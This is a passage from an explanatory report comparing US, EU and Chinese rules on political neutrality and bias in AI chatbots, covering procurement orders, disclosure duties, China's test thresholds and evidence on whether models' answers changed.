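Supporters argue that the state shouldn't buy tools with a hidden ideology. An official who uses a chatbot to summarise letters from the public works for people of every party, and can't see what the developer told the model to favour. The changes to Grok's instructions in 2025 showed that this risk is real. The order also doesn't regulate the consumer market, and it directs the budget office to give vendors latitude in how they comply.

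Some critics share the aim but object to letting the government define neutrality. The order names only one ideology, DEI, and its description of DEI includes concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Researchers study both, so an accurate answer about discrimination in hiring could seem ideological to an official. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who finds it hard to criticise testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks GSA's final wording is much less open to political abuse than the drafts, though an official could still use it to "force the hand of a vendor".

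Critics also worry about pressure on lawful speech. Companies often build their government and public products on the same model, so a change made to satisfy one customer could alter everyone's answers. Lin's ruling suggests a possible legal limit. The Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, but the government couldn't punish a company for criticising it. The appeals court's decision may weaken that protection in practice. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

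The disclosure rules are easier to defend than the neutrality rules, because an agency can ask for a system prompt or test results without deciding which opinions count as dogma. The lack of action over Grok also strengthens the critics' case, because a vague standard is more dangerous if officials apply it only to companies they dislike.

### European duties on discrimination and public debate

Neither of the EU's two main laws on AI and online platforms requires political neutrality. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and is taking effect in stages, requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Stricter duties, including checks for bias, apply to high-risk systems, such as some that help decide who gets public benefits. A summariser that played down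 women's needs in care records, as Google's Gemma did in Rickman's study, might count as high-risk.

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to civic debate, elections and fundamental rights. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that neither law is likely to stop the small shifts they found in rewritten posts and in Grok's explanations:

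- The AI Act doesn't clearly require developers to test whether a model's edits favour one side.
- A slightly slanted edit usually isn't illegal, false or discriminatory, so regulators are unlikely to treat it as a systemic risk.
- The Act's high-risk category for elections covers systems intended to influence votes, which isn't the purpose of a writing assistant.
- Under the Digital Services Act, someone would probably have to show that the edits harm public debate, and researchers haven't yet established that link.

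In the asylum story, a tool that changed "I am against this centre" to "I have some concerns" would be hard to challenge under either law, even if it did this to every opponent of the centre. A summariser that regularly left out one side's best argument would also be hard to challenge.

This is a prediction, and courts could plausibly read the law differently. The fundamental rights in the Digital Services Act include the EU Charter's right to non-discrimination, which mentions political opinion. A large platform whose writing tool consistently weakened one side's posts might therefore have to treat that as a risk. But the platform carries out its own risk assessment, so it would first have to look for the problem. The law doesn't require it to compare drafts with rewrites, or specify how large a shift would matter. A rewriting tool that isn't part of a large platform may fall outside the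 Digital Services Act altogether.

### China's required slant

Chinese law requires generative AI services to favour official ideology. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism and harmony. They must also prevent content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or damages the country's image. The measures also prohibit discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, sex and other characteristics. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

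A technical document from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, turned these duties into test scores. The company can run the tests itself or hire an outside assessor:

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering the listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
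| Questions the service should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Some of the questions a service should answer are about China's political system and history. A chatbot that refused every sensitive question would therefore fail, so developers have a reason to train it on approved answers.

These targets are much more precise than the American or European rules, but their baseline is the official position. An answer that gave equal space to arguments for and against Taiwan's independence might pass an even-handedness test and still fail the Chinese one. The penalty is also more severe than in the United States, where a company that rejects the terms loses a customer. A company that can't meet the Chinese rules may be unable to offer its service to the public.

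### Whether the rules changed the answers

The evidence that government rules change how models behave is strongest for China. Models there refuse far more political questions than American ones do, but no study has separated the law's effect from companies' other reasons for caution.

No published study compares models' answers before and after the American order took effect. Companies publicised their work on neutrality in the months that followed. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, links Anthropic's announcement to pressure from the administration, but according to a correction to the article, Anthropic began training for neutrality in early 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5, which had lower bias scores, about two weeks after Trump signed the order, too soon for the order to explain much of the improvement. Almost a year later,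 the *Washington Post* found mostly left-leaning arguments in GPT-5.5's short answers.

Those results come from the versions that companies sell to the public or to developers. The order applies to what agencies buy, and Hickok points out that outsiders can't see how the government versions differ or how they perform in tests. Agencies can demand the vendors' bias results, but the budget office's guidance doesn't require them to publish any.
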